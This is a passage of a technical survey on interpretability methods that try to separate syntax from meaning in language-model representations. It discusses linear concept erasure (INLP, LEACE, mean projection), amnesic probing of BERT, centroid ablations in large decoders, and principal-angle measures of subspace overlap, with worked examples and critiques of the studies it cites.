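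Two properties can be correlated in the text even if the network represents them along perpendicular axes. INLP stops only when no linear classifier can predict the label, so it also has to remove any other property that predicts the label.

### The smallest edit that erases a label

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what a linear eraser has to do. They proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

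- No linear predictor of the label has a lower loss than one that ignores the vector.
- The average vector is the same for every label.
- Every coordinate of the vector has zero covariance with every label. (Covariance is the average product of two quantities after subtracting their means.)

The result holds for any convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy that most probes minimise. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss over the words with a given label is at least as high as its loss on their average vector. If all labels have the same average vector, the predictor can therefore do no better than one that makes the same prediction for every word.

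Now let Σ be the matrix of covariances between the vector's coordinates and the labels. If a linear map P edits the vectors, the new covariances are PΣ. So P erases the label exactly when it sends every column of Σ to zero. Many maps do this, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that moves the vectors least, in average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − S⁻¹ΠS(x − μ),

where μ is the average vector. S is a whitening map, which stretches and rotates the space so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Π is the perpendicular projection onto the columns of SΣ, which are the directions in the whitened space that correlate with the label. S⁻¹ undoes the whitening. (If some directions never vary, a pseudoinverse takes the place of S⁻¹.) There are no rounds of training, because the formula needs only averages and covariances.

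Whitening makes the edit as small as possible. In the whitened space, two directions are perpendicular exactly when the quantities they measure are uncorrelated, so a perpendicular projection removes only the part of each coordinate that is predictable from the label's directions. In the original space, the same edit is usually an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant.

For the ten nouns, the covariances of z and m with the label z are 1 and 0.6. The formula then gives

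r(z, m) = (z, m) − z(1, 0.6) = (0, m − 0.6z).

| Noun (z, m) | Number out of ten | What remains: m − 0.6z |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | 4 | −0.4 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1.6 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 1.6 |

The average is now 0 for both subjects and objects, so z is linearly erased. The sign of the remaining number still shows whether the noun is alive, so this is much better than INLP's (0, 0). But the correlation with m has fallen from 1 to 0.8, and a later layer trained on values of 1 or −1 in this coordinate now receives values ranging from −1.6 to 1.6.

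Any linear eraser must send (1, 0.6) to zero, which in two dimensions leaves only multiples of m − 0.6z, so none could keep more. The requirement that z be unpredictable therefore causes the damage to meaning, and a better algorithm can't avoid it.

One can avoid this by changing the text so that all four kinds of noun are equally common. The covariances would then be 1 and 0, and LEACE would leave (0, m). On ordinary text, though, m would again predict z for eight nouns out of ten. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a method that erases one label while preserving the vectors' covariance with another. With m as the label to preserve, SPLINCE could only scale up m − 0.6z, whose correlation with m would still be 0.8.

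Mean projection is a simpler alternative to LEACE that deletes the differences between the labels' average vectors by perpendicular projection. On the ten nouns it also leaves a multiple of m − 0.6z, but it moves the vectors further, by an average squared distance of 1.53 compared with 1.36 for LEACE. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that one such projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

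The same difference appears in BERT. When Ravfogel's team used 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. With LEACE, which needs to delete only one direction for a binary label, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What a linear eraser leaves behind

The table of ten nouns also shows how syntactic information can survive linear erasure. The remaining number has an absolute value of 0.4 when z and m agree and 1.6 when they disagree. A nonlinear classifier can therefore recover z for every noun by reading m from the number's sign and using its absolute value to tell whether z agrees with m.

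This happens in real vectors too. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier for gender in GloVe vectors to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than chance, so one probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is gone.

A simple cut-off still recovers some syntax from the ten nouns, since predicting "subject" whenever the remaining number is positive is right for eight of them. A trained linear probe would not learn this rule, because its loss also depends on how large the errors are. The two exceptions, at 1.6 and −1.6, exactly cancel the eight smaller values that fit the rule, so the probe's best weight is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the general point that even when averages are equal, a linear score can be informative as measured by how well it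 ranks cases.

Information erased over a whole dataset may also still be recoverable within a subset. Among the living things in the table, subjects are at 0.4 and an object is at 1.6, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed this problem with gender, which might be unpredictable across all biographies but predictable among nurses. They therefore trained each round's classifier on one randomly chosen profession. A researcher removing syntax could likewise train each round's classifier on one randomly chosen class of meanings.

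Removing nonlinear traces is much harder. Belrose and colleagues note that erasers designed against one kind of nonlinear classifier often fail against others. They conjecture that, unless one knows how the data arose, no practical method can stop all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to edit the vectors. One reason it gives for this change is that every linear projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds reduce them to zero.

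### What BERT needs to predict a word

A probe shows that information is present, but the model may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, therefore used INLP to erase a label from BERT's vectors and measured how well BERT could still predict words. If the model relies on the label, its predictions should get worse.

They erased six labels, one at a time, from the final layer of the smaller BERT. Four were narrowly syntactic: the type of dependency relation, such as subject or object; a coarse part of speech with 12 classes; the start of a phrase; and the end of a phrase. The other two were a finer set of 45 part-of-speech tags and the type of named entity, such as person or place, which is closer to meaning. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

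In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

| Label erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
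| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Part of speech matters a good deal by this test. The result for dependency relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing them deletes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and deleting 738 random directions is nearly as harmful. Erasing phrase boundaries slightly improved word prediction, although a probe could detect them with about 84% accuracy before they were erased.

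Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a label's probe accuracy and the effect of erasing it, and concluded that probing does not reveal what a model uses. But raw probe accuracy is a poor basis for comparing labels, because always guessing the most common class is right 86% of the time for named entities and only 11% for dependency relations. When these guessing scores are subtracted from probe accuracy, their figures give a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the damage from erasure. With only six labels, neither correlation is strong evidence, and erasing labels with more classes also removed more directions.

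In another experiment, the team hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context. Erasing the coarse part of speech then lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. The losses fell very unevenly:

| Type of hidden word | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the", "a") | 82.3% | 16.6% |
| Conjunction ("and", "or") | 78.0% | 4.3% |
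| Verb | 46.7% | 35.0% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 34.3% |

With the part-of-speech directions removed, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in one set of sentences. It often failed to predict a function word where the sentence needed one. Its accuracy on nouns and verbs, which depends more on the topic of the sentence, fell much less. This is some evidence that word class and content are separable in BERT, even with a method as crude as INLP.

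### Repeating the test with fewer directions

INLP's results are hard to interpret because it deletes many directions. Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe's direction tilts towards properties correlated with the one it is trained to predict. This happens in every round, so each projection can delete some unrelated information.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the three labels whose data were available. INLP removed 779, 765 and 240 directions. Mean projection and LEACE removed one direction per class, for totals of 41, 45 and 12. In each cell below, the first number is BERT's accuracy on visible words after erasing the label, and the second is its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

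| Label erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than erasing the label in two of the three cases, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses the labels. With mean projection and LEACE, random deletion did almost nothing, while erasing the label always did some harm. BERT seems to use all three labels, but far less than the 2020 figures suggested. For example, erasing dependency relations caused a drop of 87 points in the original study and 7 points with LEACE.

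Mean projection lowered word-prediction accuracy by twice as much as LEACE did, although both left probes for dependency relations equally close to guessing (14.3%, when guessing gives 11.4%). This is probably because mean projection changes the vectors more. The average cosine similarity between the edited and original vectors was between 0.89 and 0.95 after LEACE and between 0.80 and 0.91 after mean projection. So even LEACE's 7-point drop is best read as an upper estimate of what BERT loses with the linear information about dependency relations.

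Dobrzeniecka and colleagues and the original team both ran a further check. They gave the model the correct label as an additional input and retrained its final prediction step. If the erasure had removed only the label, accuracy should recover. It rose to nearly 97% with mean projection and LEACE for all three labels, but only to 87.1% with INLP for dependency relations. (Recovery can exceed the original 94% because the retraining itself helps.)

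However, the check can miss damage to correlated properties. For the ten nouns, LEACE leaves m − 0.6z. Given the correct z, the model can add 0.6z and recover m exactly, so LEACE would pass even though it distorted the meaning coordinate. INLP leaves nothing, and z alone predicts m for only eight of the ten nouns, so INLP would fail. Full recovery therefore shows that the model can repair any damage once it has the label, but the erasure may still have distorted other properties.

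The new results for individual word classes resemble the old ones. After LEACE removed coarse part-of-speech information, accuracy fell by 68 points on determiners, did not change on verbs, and rose by one point on nouns. Judging by the percentages, some classes probably contained only a handful of words. Dobrzeniecka's team reports a single run per experiment, though they say other runs gave similar results.

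### Later layers can rebuild the property

All these experiments erased a label from one layer. If that layer is not the last, the layers above it may restore the label. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing the coarse part of speech from each layer in turn and training new probes on the layers above. With the words visible, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 points when the label was erased from one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when it was erased from an upper layer.

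Transformer layers are nonlinear, so they can make traces that a linear classifier misses usable by one. For the ten nouns, a layer that computed the size of m − 0.6z could restore z completely. So if erasing syntax in an early layer has little effect, the network may not need syntax, or later layers may have recovered it.

The effect of erasing information also depends on the layer. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's final layer did not lower accuracy when the word was visible, but erasing them from the middle layers lowered it somewhat when the word was masked. BERT may use phrase structure in its middle layers but not in its final one.

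Later layers can rebuild an erased label, so Belrose and colleagues erased it at every layer, a method they call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, edited its vectors, ran the next layer on the edited vectors, and repeated this up to the top layer. INLP can't be used this way, because so many deletions in every layer would reduce the model's output to gibberish. At certain layers in some models, LEACE's oblique projection made the vectors grow without limit, so the team blended it with a perpendicular one.

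They scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven decoder models released in 2023 and measured the bits needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. This rose from 0.62 to 1.96 for the largest LLaMA model they tested, and from 0.62 to 3.20 for the largest Pythia model. Erasing random subspaces of the same size had little or no effect, so these models depend on directions that correlate with part of speech.

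It is less clear whether they depend that heavily on part of speech itself. A model that predicts from token frequency alone has a loss of 2.66 bits on the Pythia data. The scrubbed Pythia model did worse, even though removing part-of-speech information should not stop a model from using the topic or word frequencies. Scrubbing probably disrupted more than part of speech, either by removing correlated information or by giving each layer vectors unlike any it had received in training.

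### Erasing syntax and measuring meaning

Word prediction draws on both syntax and meaning, so it can't show whether erasing syntax leaves meaning intact. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) came closer to a direct test in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*. They trained small transformers from scratch on 80,000 artificial English sentences. Some models learned to translate the sentences into Japanese, and others learned semantic parsing, converting each sentence into a logical formula that expresses who did what.

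The tests used structures missing from the training data. For example, the training data might include "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam", where "on the table" modifies the direct object, while the test included "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where "in the room" modifies the indirect object. The full models got only about half of the test examples right. Kumon and Yanaka then searched for a subset of each network's weights that did better, and found subnetworks with about 91% accuracy on both tasks.

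They erased either phrase boundaries or dependency relations from every layer. Erasing phrase boundaries reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero in both tasks. Erasing dependency relations did the same in semantic parsing but did less harm in translation.

Scrubbing left word meanings almost intact. A linear classifier had to translate every content word in a sentence separately, using the vectors from the top of the encoder. For the translation subnetwork, it succeeded on 87.9% of sentences before scrubbing, 83.8% after removing phrase boundaries and 89.3% after removing dependency relations.

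So linear erasure of syntax can leave the meanings of words in place while the model loses the ability to work out what the sentence means. We would expect this if sentence meaning depends on structure, as in "The dog bit the man". But the scoring exaggerates the loss, because an output counted as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly, so a translation with every word right but two in the wrong order scored zero.

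The artificial data also made the separation easier. Kumon and Yanaka generated their sentences from a grammar with fixed word lists, which presumably kept structure and vocabulary less correlated than they are in natural text. Erasing syntax removes less information about meaning when this correlation is weaker. The same method could well remove more word meaning from a large model trained on ordinary text.

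The reverse experiment, erasing meaning and measuring syntax, is difficult with these tools because meaning has no short list of labels. The SemCor data for the 2019 sense probe contained more than 33,000 senses, while the smaller BERT has 768 dimensions, so the differences between the sense averages would almost certainly span the whole space. LEACE would then map every vector to the same point, erasing the syntax too. One could erase a single semantic property, such as whether a noun is alive, but that is a very small part of meaning. Acevedo and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting an estimate of one sentence's meaning at a time.

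## Averaging sentences that share a structure or a meaning

If several sentences have the same structure but unrelated content, the average of their vectors should keep the structure while most of the content cancels out. Averaging several translations of one sentence should likewise keep its meaning. Neither method requires a trained classifier.

### Estimating the syntax in GPT-2's vectors

In *Disentangling Syntax and Semantics in the Brain with Deep Networks*, Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2021) used such averages to find which parts of GPT-2's vectors predict brain activity. They made ten artificial counterparts for each sentence in 27 spoken stories. One program replaced every word with a random word that had the same part of speech and grammatical relation, and another corrected the grammar. For example, "A boy goes to a pool" could be a counterpart of "The cat is on the mat". They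 kept the sentences whose parse trees were closest to the original's and averaged GPT-2's ninth-layer vectors over them.

The method assumes that each vector is the sum of two parts, one shared by all sentences with the same structure and one that varies around zero. If the varying parts are independent, averaging ten sentences shrinks their contribution to about a third of its usual length (1/√10). In practice, the average stabilised after about eight sentences. The team defined semantics as whatever remained after subtracting this average from the original sentence's vector. They acknowledge that this definition is coarse because it includes style and emotional tone.

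The varying part does not average to zero if structure and meaning are correlated. Among the ten nouns from the linear erasure example, the five subjects average (1, 0.6) because four of them are living things. The 0.6 is information about meaning, and averaging over more subjects would not remove it.

Caucheteux and colleagues checked for such leakage on 100 Wikipedia sentences. Linear models could predict a word's part of speech and the depth of the parse tree from the averages, but not the word's frequency, semantic category or context-free vector. They could predict all five from the full vectors. The averages therefore seem to contain little of this information about meaning, at least in a form that a linear model can use.

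The team then used both components to predict brain activity in fMRI recordings of 345 people listening to the stories. Syntax and semantics were both associated with activity across a wide and partly shared network of brain areas. The team took this as evidence against separate modules, but a brain area could represent both along different directions, so the overlap is not evidence against separate subspaces. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) reused the method and added the vectors of upcoming words. This improved the predictions most when the added words reached five words ahead for syntax and eight for semantics.

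### Syntactic and semantic centroids

Acevedo and colleagues used averages to estimate meaning as well as syntax. They mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, a decoder from late 2024 with 671 billion parameters, and repeated the analyses on two much smaller decoders, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b.

The researchers had Gemini write English sentences of six to ten words for a list of part-of-speech templates. After dropping templates with fewer than five sentences, they had 2,098 sentences across 96 templates, or about 22 per template. Gemini and ChatGPT then wrote a syntactic twin for each sentence, with the same template and an unrelated meaning. On average, the twins shared a tenth of their words with the originals.

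The syntactic centroid S of a sentence is the average vector of all the twins that share its template. For "We must carefully observe the rules", these include "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items". The semantic centroid T is the average vector of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither average includes the original sentence or its English paraphrase. Otherwise, removing a centroid could make the two sentences look less similar simply because the centroid included one of them.

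To remove, or ablate, the syntax of a sentence with vector X, the team subtracted its projection onto S:

X − (X·S / S·S) S.

If X is (5, 3, 4) and S is (1, 1, 0), then X·S is 8 and S·S is 2. The ablation subtracts (8/2)S, or (4, 4, 0), and leaves (1, −1, 4), which is perpendicular to S. Ablating meaning works the same way with T. All sentences with the same template lose the same syntactic direction, but each loses its own semantic direction.

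Subtracting the whole centroid is simpler than ablating it, but can create similarity where there was none. For example, the vectors (0, 0, 4) and (2, −2, 0) have a dot product of 0. Both are perpendicular to the centroid (1, 1, 0), so ablation leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the centroid gives (−1, −1, 4) and (1, −3, 0), whose dot product is 2 because both now contain the negated centroid. Acevedo and colleagues saw a large artificial rise in similarity when they subtracted the vector of the Spanish translation from the vectors of sentences and their paraphrases.

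Translations can also share structure with the original. The Spanish version of the example, "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas", has a modal verb, a main verb, an adverb and an object, much like the English, so the semantic centroid may contain some syntax. Including languages as different as Turkish and Chinese in the average should dilute it, and the probe results below suggest that little of it remains.

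### Comparing neighbours instead of vectors

The team did not measure similarity by comparing each sentence directly with its twin or paraphrase. They compared neighbourhoods. Suppose that sentence 7 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 1 among the originals. The measure then asks how close twin 7 is to twin 1, compared with all the other twins. If it is the closest, its rank is 1. The calculation covers every sentence and also runs in the other direction, from the twins to the originals:

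similarity = 1 − (1/N²)(sum of ranks among the twins + sum of ranks among the originals),

where N is the number of sentences. With 2,000 sentences and unrelated neighbourhoods, the average rank is about 1,000 and the similarity is about 0. If the average rank is 200, the similarity is 0.8. If every nearest neighbour is the same in both sets, it is almost exactly 1. As a check, the team paired sentences at random and found a similarity of about 0 at every layer.

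The similarity between sentences and their twins was above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3 when the team concatenated the token vectors, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. A similarity of 0.7 means that the nearest neighbour in one set ranks, on average, in about the 15th percentile in the other. Removing the syntactic centroids lowered the similarity substantially. Removing the centroid of a different, randomly chosen template usually lowered it less, but the effect on the concatenated vectors was unexpectedly strong in the middle layers, and the team did not explain why.

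Similarity between sentences and their paraphrases followed a different profile, starting low in the early layers, rising in the central ones, and falling clearly only at the last layer. This makes sense if early layers mostly represent the words and their order, which differ between paraphrases, and later layers combine them into a meaning. Removing a sentence's semantic centroid had the strongest effect in the central layers, and removing a random sentence's semantic centroid instead had less effect. Qwen2-7b behaved similarly, but in Gemma3-12b the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dipped.

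### Removing one and measuring the other

The team then removed the semantic centroid, which hardly changed the similarity between twins. Removing a random semantic centroid had a comparable effect. Removing the syntactic centroid clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the central layers, and lowered it more than removing a random syntactic centroid did. But the similarity remained well above zero.

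The first of these results is weaker evidence than it appears. As the team describe the procedure, they removed the original sentence's semantic centroid from both the original and its twin. The twin has an unrelated meaning, so most of that meaning should have remained. The test therefore shows that the two sentences still match in structure when one of them loses its meaning, but not what would happen if both did.

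The two results also come from different vectors. The team concatenated the vectors of the last three tokens to measure syntax and averaged them to measure meaning, because those methods gave the strongest signal for each property. The asymmetry might be different if both measurements used the same pooling method.

Acevedo and colleagues consider the asymmetry compatible with the view that syntax is autonomous. They also relate it to the order in which a model learns. They used Pythia-6.9b, a small decoder with copies released from many stages of training, and measured how much of each sentence vector lay along the syntactic and semantic centroids at each stage. The syntactic share peaked much earlier than the semantic share, which built up gradually in the central layers. This fits the idea that meaning builds on syntax, but a model could also learn word classes first because they are easier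 to predict from short stretches of text.

### Testing the ablations with probes

The team also tested whether a sentence's template and its paraphrase could still be identified after the ablations. For the template, they trained a linear classifier on the twins to choose among the 96 templates, and tested it on the original sentences. For meaning, they compared each sentence with all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counted how often the right one was among the top three (recall@3). Each cell below gives the template score first and the paraphrase score second.

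| Removed from the original sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7b | Gemma3-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.55 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| Its syntactic centroid | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.53 |
| A random syntactic centroid | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.54 |

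The results look like a double dissociation. In all three models, removing the semantic centroid lowers recall and leaves template accuracy unchanged, while removing the syntactic centroid destroys template accuracy and slightly improves recall. Removing random centroids has little effect, so the damage depends on which direction is removed.

The template result is partly a consequence of the method. The classifier learned from the twins, and the syntactic centroid is the average of the twins with the same template. The centroid is therefore close to the direction the classifier uses to recognise that template, and the ablation removes this direction from the test sentences. The team did not train a new classifier on the ablated vectors, so the low scores show that the old classifier no longer works, but not that the information is gone.

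A new classifier could identify the template almost perfectly. Ablation makes each sentence exactly perpendicular to the centroid of its own template, and it would be perpendicular to any of the other 95 only by chance. The classifier could therefore compute the sentence's dot product with each of the 96 centroids and pick the template whose dot product is zero. This rule is nonlinear because it depends on the size of the dot product regardless of its sign. The ablation leaks the template because it uses the template to decide which direction to remove. Linear erasure methods like LEACE avoid this particular leak by applying the same map to every sentence.

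The semantic result has a different weakness, in that most of what makes paraphrases recognisable evidently lies outside the semantic centroid. After the ablation, DeepSeek-V3's vectors still matched 66% of sentences to their paraphrases, although choosing three paraphrases at random would succeed less than 1% of the time. Some of the remaining similarity may come from vocabulary. The team removed paraphrases that shared more than 65% of their words with the original, but the rest can still share several English words with it, and translations contain none of these words.

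Each score in the table is also the best across all layers, so scores in the same column may come from different layers. If semantic ablation lowered recall to 0.40 in the central layers but only to 0.66 in another layer, the table would show 0.66. Every score comes from a single run, so it is hard to tell whether small differences, such as Qwen2-7b's rise from 0.91 to 0.92, are meaningful.

### Why the two measures of meaning disagree

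Removing syntax lowers the neighbourhood similarity of paraphrases but raises recall. If both measures depended only on how much meaning survives, they should not move in opposite directions. Acevedo and colleagues note the rise in recall and call for further study.

One possible explanation is that neighbourhood similarity between paraphrases partly reflects syntax. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "You could neatly arrange the items" share a template, so they may be close neighbours among the originals. If the language model writing the paraphrases turns both into passives, such as "The rules must be followed with care" and "The items could be arranged with care", the paraphrases will also be close neighbours because of their structure. This agreement raises the similarity score, even though the two sentences have unrelated meanings. Removing the template from the originals would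 break the agreement and lower the score without any loss of meaning.

Removing the syntactic component would improve recall. Recall compares each sentence directly with the paraphrases, and the right paraphrase has a different structure by design. Some wrong paraphrases happen to be closer in structure to the original, which inflates their similarity to it. Without the syntactic component, the comparison depends more on the meaning that the sentence and its paraphrase share. On this account, recall is the better measure of meaning here, and the fall in neighbourhood similarity is weak evidence about whether meaning depends on syntax.

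The rise in recall does not rule out the team's explanation of the asymmetry, that removing syntax also removes some information about meaning. The candidate sentences mostly describe unrelated events, so the test rarely requires a model to distinguish "The dog bit the man" from a sentence in which the man bites the dog. Recall could therefore improve even if the ablation had removed all information about who did what to whom.

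One could test these explanations by adding such role-swapped sentences to the candidates and using paraphrases of each template with many different structures. If neighbourhood similarity then stopped falling after syntactic ablation, the first explanation would probably be right.

### The average vector

The two measures also treat the overall average of the vectors differently. This matters because language model vectors often lie in a narrow cone and so share a large common component. For the recall test and the template classifier, the team first subtracted the average over all sentences, a step called mean-centring. They describe no such step for the neighbourhood curves and argue that a distance-based measure does not need it, because moving every vector by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged.

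Subtracting the same vector from every representation leaves the ordinary distances between them unchanged, but the team scaled every vector to length 1 before comparing them, and in that case subtraction can change which vector is nearest. For example, let a = (10, 1), b = (10, −1) and c = (10, 4). After scaling, a's nearest neighbour is b, because the angle between a and b is about 11 degrees, compared with 16 degrees between a and c. Subtracting (10, 0) from all three original vectors gives (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 4). After scaling, a and c coincide and b is on the opposite side, so a's nearest neighbour is now c.

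A common component also affects the ablations, because without centring every centroid contains it, and removing any centroid removes part of it. This could explain why random syntactic centroids had such a strong effect in the middle layers. Some of an ablation's effect would then have nothing to do with syntax or meaning, so its size alone would be misleading. Comparing the effects of removing the right centroid and a random one is more reliable, because both centroids contain the common component.

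### How much the centroids capture

To see how much of each vector the centroids account for, the team centred the vectors and measured the share of their squared length that lay along each centroid. In the earlier example, X = (5, 3, 4) has a squared length of 50, and its projection onto S, (4, 4, 0), has a squared length of 32, so S accounts for 64%. In real sentences, the syntactic share was larger in the early layers and the semantic share in the central ones, but the two together reached at most about 40%.

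The remaining 60% or more of the squared length could be information that is neither syntactic nor semantic, such as the choice of particular words. Acevedo and colleagues think the centroids are more likely to be only partial estimates of syntax and meaning. Judging by their tests, more translations would probably not improve these estimates much, but they suggest that combining the sentences nonlinearly might. A component with a small share of the squared length can still be decisive for predicting the next word, so these shares don't measure how much information each component carries.

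The syntactic centroids can miss whether a sentence's final phrase modifies the verb, as in "ate the mango with a spoon", or a noun, as in "liked the twist in the plot". The templates do not show this difference, so both kinds of sentence can contribute to the same centroid. Averaging them blurs the difference, and removing the average then leaves it in the vectors. The team's manual checks suggest that such mixtures are uncommon in their data. Caucheteux and colleagues selected counterparts by comparing parse trees, so their averages should be less prone to the problem.

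The ablations also do not identify a fixed subspace for either property, because the team removed only one direction from each sentence. The 96 syntactic centroids together span at most 96 dimensions. Projecting this whole subspace out of every sentence would be a stronger test, and it would remove the zero that reveals a sentence's template. The semantic centroids are harder to combine because there is one for every sentence, and about 2,000 of them could span up to 2,000 dimensions. Removing all of those dimensions could also remove much of the syntactic information.

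For the same reason, the angle between the two centroids is only limited evidence that the syntactic and semantic subspaces are orthogonal. After centring, a sentence's syntactic and semantic centroids had an average cosine similarity of 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. But this compares each sentence's syntactic centroid only with its own semantic centroid. One sentence's syntactic centroid could still point in nearly the same direction as another sentence's semantic centroid, or as a combination of several, and the subspaces that the centroids span would then overlap.

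## Measuring whether two subspaces are orthogonal

The 84-degree angle that Acevedo and colleagues measured is between two single directions. Comparing two subspaces with several dimensions each requires several angles, which are large or small only relative to the angles expected by chance.

### Principal angles

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one and a unit vector in the other. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between a new pair of unit vectors, where each vector must be perpendicular to those already chosen from its subspace. There are as many principal angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions.

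Suppose syntax occupies the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and meaning occupies the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.71, 0.71). Both planes contain (1, 0, 0), so the first principal angle between them is 0 degrees. The second is the angle between the remaining basis vectors, which is 45 degrees.

Two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so they cannot be orthogonal. In general, subspaces of dimensions k and l can be orthogonal in a space of d dimensions only if k + l is at most d. When INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase dependency relations, it therefore had to damage any semantic subspace with more than 30 dimensions.

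In practice, one computes the principal angles from two matrices, Q₁ and Q₂, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the respective subspaces. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the angles. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. For a diagonal matrix with positive entries, they are the diagonal entries. For the two planes, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are 1 and 0.71.

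The sum of the squared cosines gives an overlap score, which is 1.5 in this example. If P₁ and P₂ are the projections onto the two subspaces, the score equals ‖P₁P₂‖², the sum of the squared entries of their product. It is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and reaches its maximum, the smaller of k and l, when one subspace contains the other. Dividing by that maximum gives the average squared cosine, here 0.75. Some papers average the cosines without squaring them, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does for a Llama model. The two kinds of score are not comparable, because if every cosine is 0.1, the average cosine is 0.1 but the average squared cosine is 0.01.

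Another test compares the sum of several subspaces' dimensions with the dimension of the space they span together. If the sum is larger, the subspaces share directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses this test and treats the absence of shared directions as equivalent to orthogonality, which is a stronger property. For example, two lines at 45 degrees share no direction and together span a plane, so they pass the test even though they are not orthogonal.

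### How much overlap to expect by chance

Take a fixed unit vector and a random subspace of k dimensions. On average, the projection of the vector onto the subspace has a squared length of k/d, because no direction is favoured and k of the d directions are in the subspace. A second subspace of l dimensions has l perpendicular unit vectors, so the expected overlap score is

kl/d.

For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the average squared cosine is k/d. With 64-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768 dimensions, this is 0.083, or a typical angle of about 73 degrees. With six-dimensional subspaces, it is 0.008, or about 85 degrees. Small subspaces of a large space are therefore nearly orthogonal even if no method has separated them.

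*Flag Varieties* (2026) confirms the formula on real networks. Each of GPT-2's attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer) works with 64 of 768 dimensions. In an untrained GPT-2, the average overlap between heads was 0.083, which is the chance level. In trained versions of GPT-2 and a small Llama model, the overlap was above chance in every layer. Training evidently does not generally push the overlap between parts of a network below chance, so an overlap well below chance would be notable.

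An overlap at chance level can still be small enough that deleting either subspace does little harm to the other, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned to separate them.

An average can also hide a shared direction. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their average squared cosine is 1/64, or 0.016, which is far below chance. Yet deleting one subspace would completely remove the shared direction from the other. Reporting the smallest angle as well as the average is therefore safer.

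The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. Language model vectors vary much more along some directions than others, so two probes may both favour those directions and overlap by more than kl/d for reasons unrelated to syntax or meaning. A stricter baseline would be the overlap between probes trained on shuffled labels.

Acevedo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.1 between their centroids, or an angle of about 84 degrees. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically below 0.02, so the centroids are nearly perpendicular but more alike than random directions would be.

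### The 2019 comparison

Coenen and colleagues suggested in a short appendix that BERT's sense and syntax subspaces are perpendicular. They took the matrix A of their sense probe and the matrix B of Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and found that the singular values of AᵀB and ABᵀ fell to zero more quickly than those of A or B alone. They concluded that this "suggests that A and B are orthogonal to each other".

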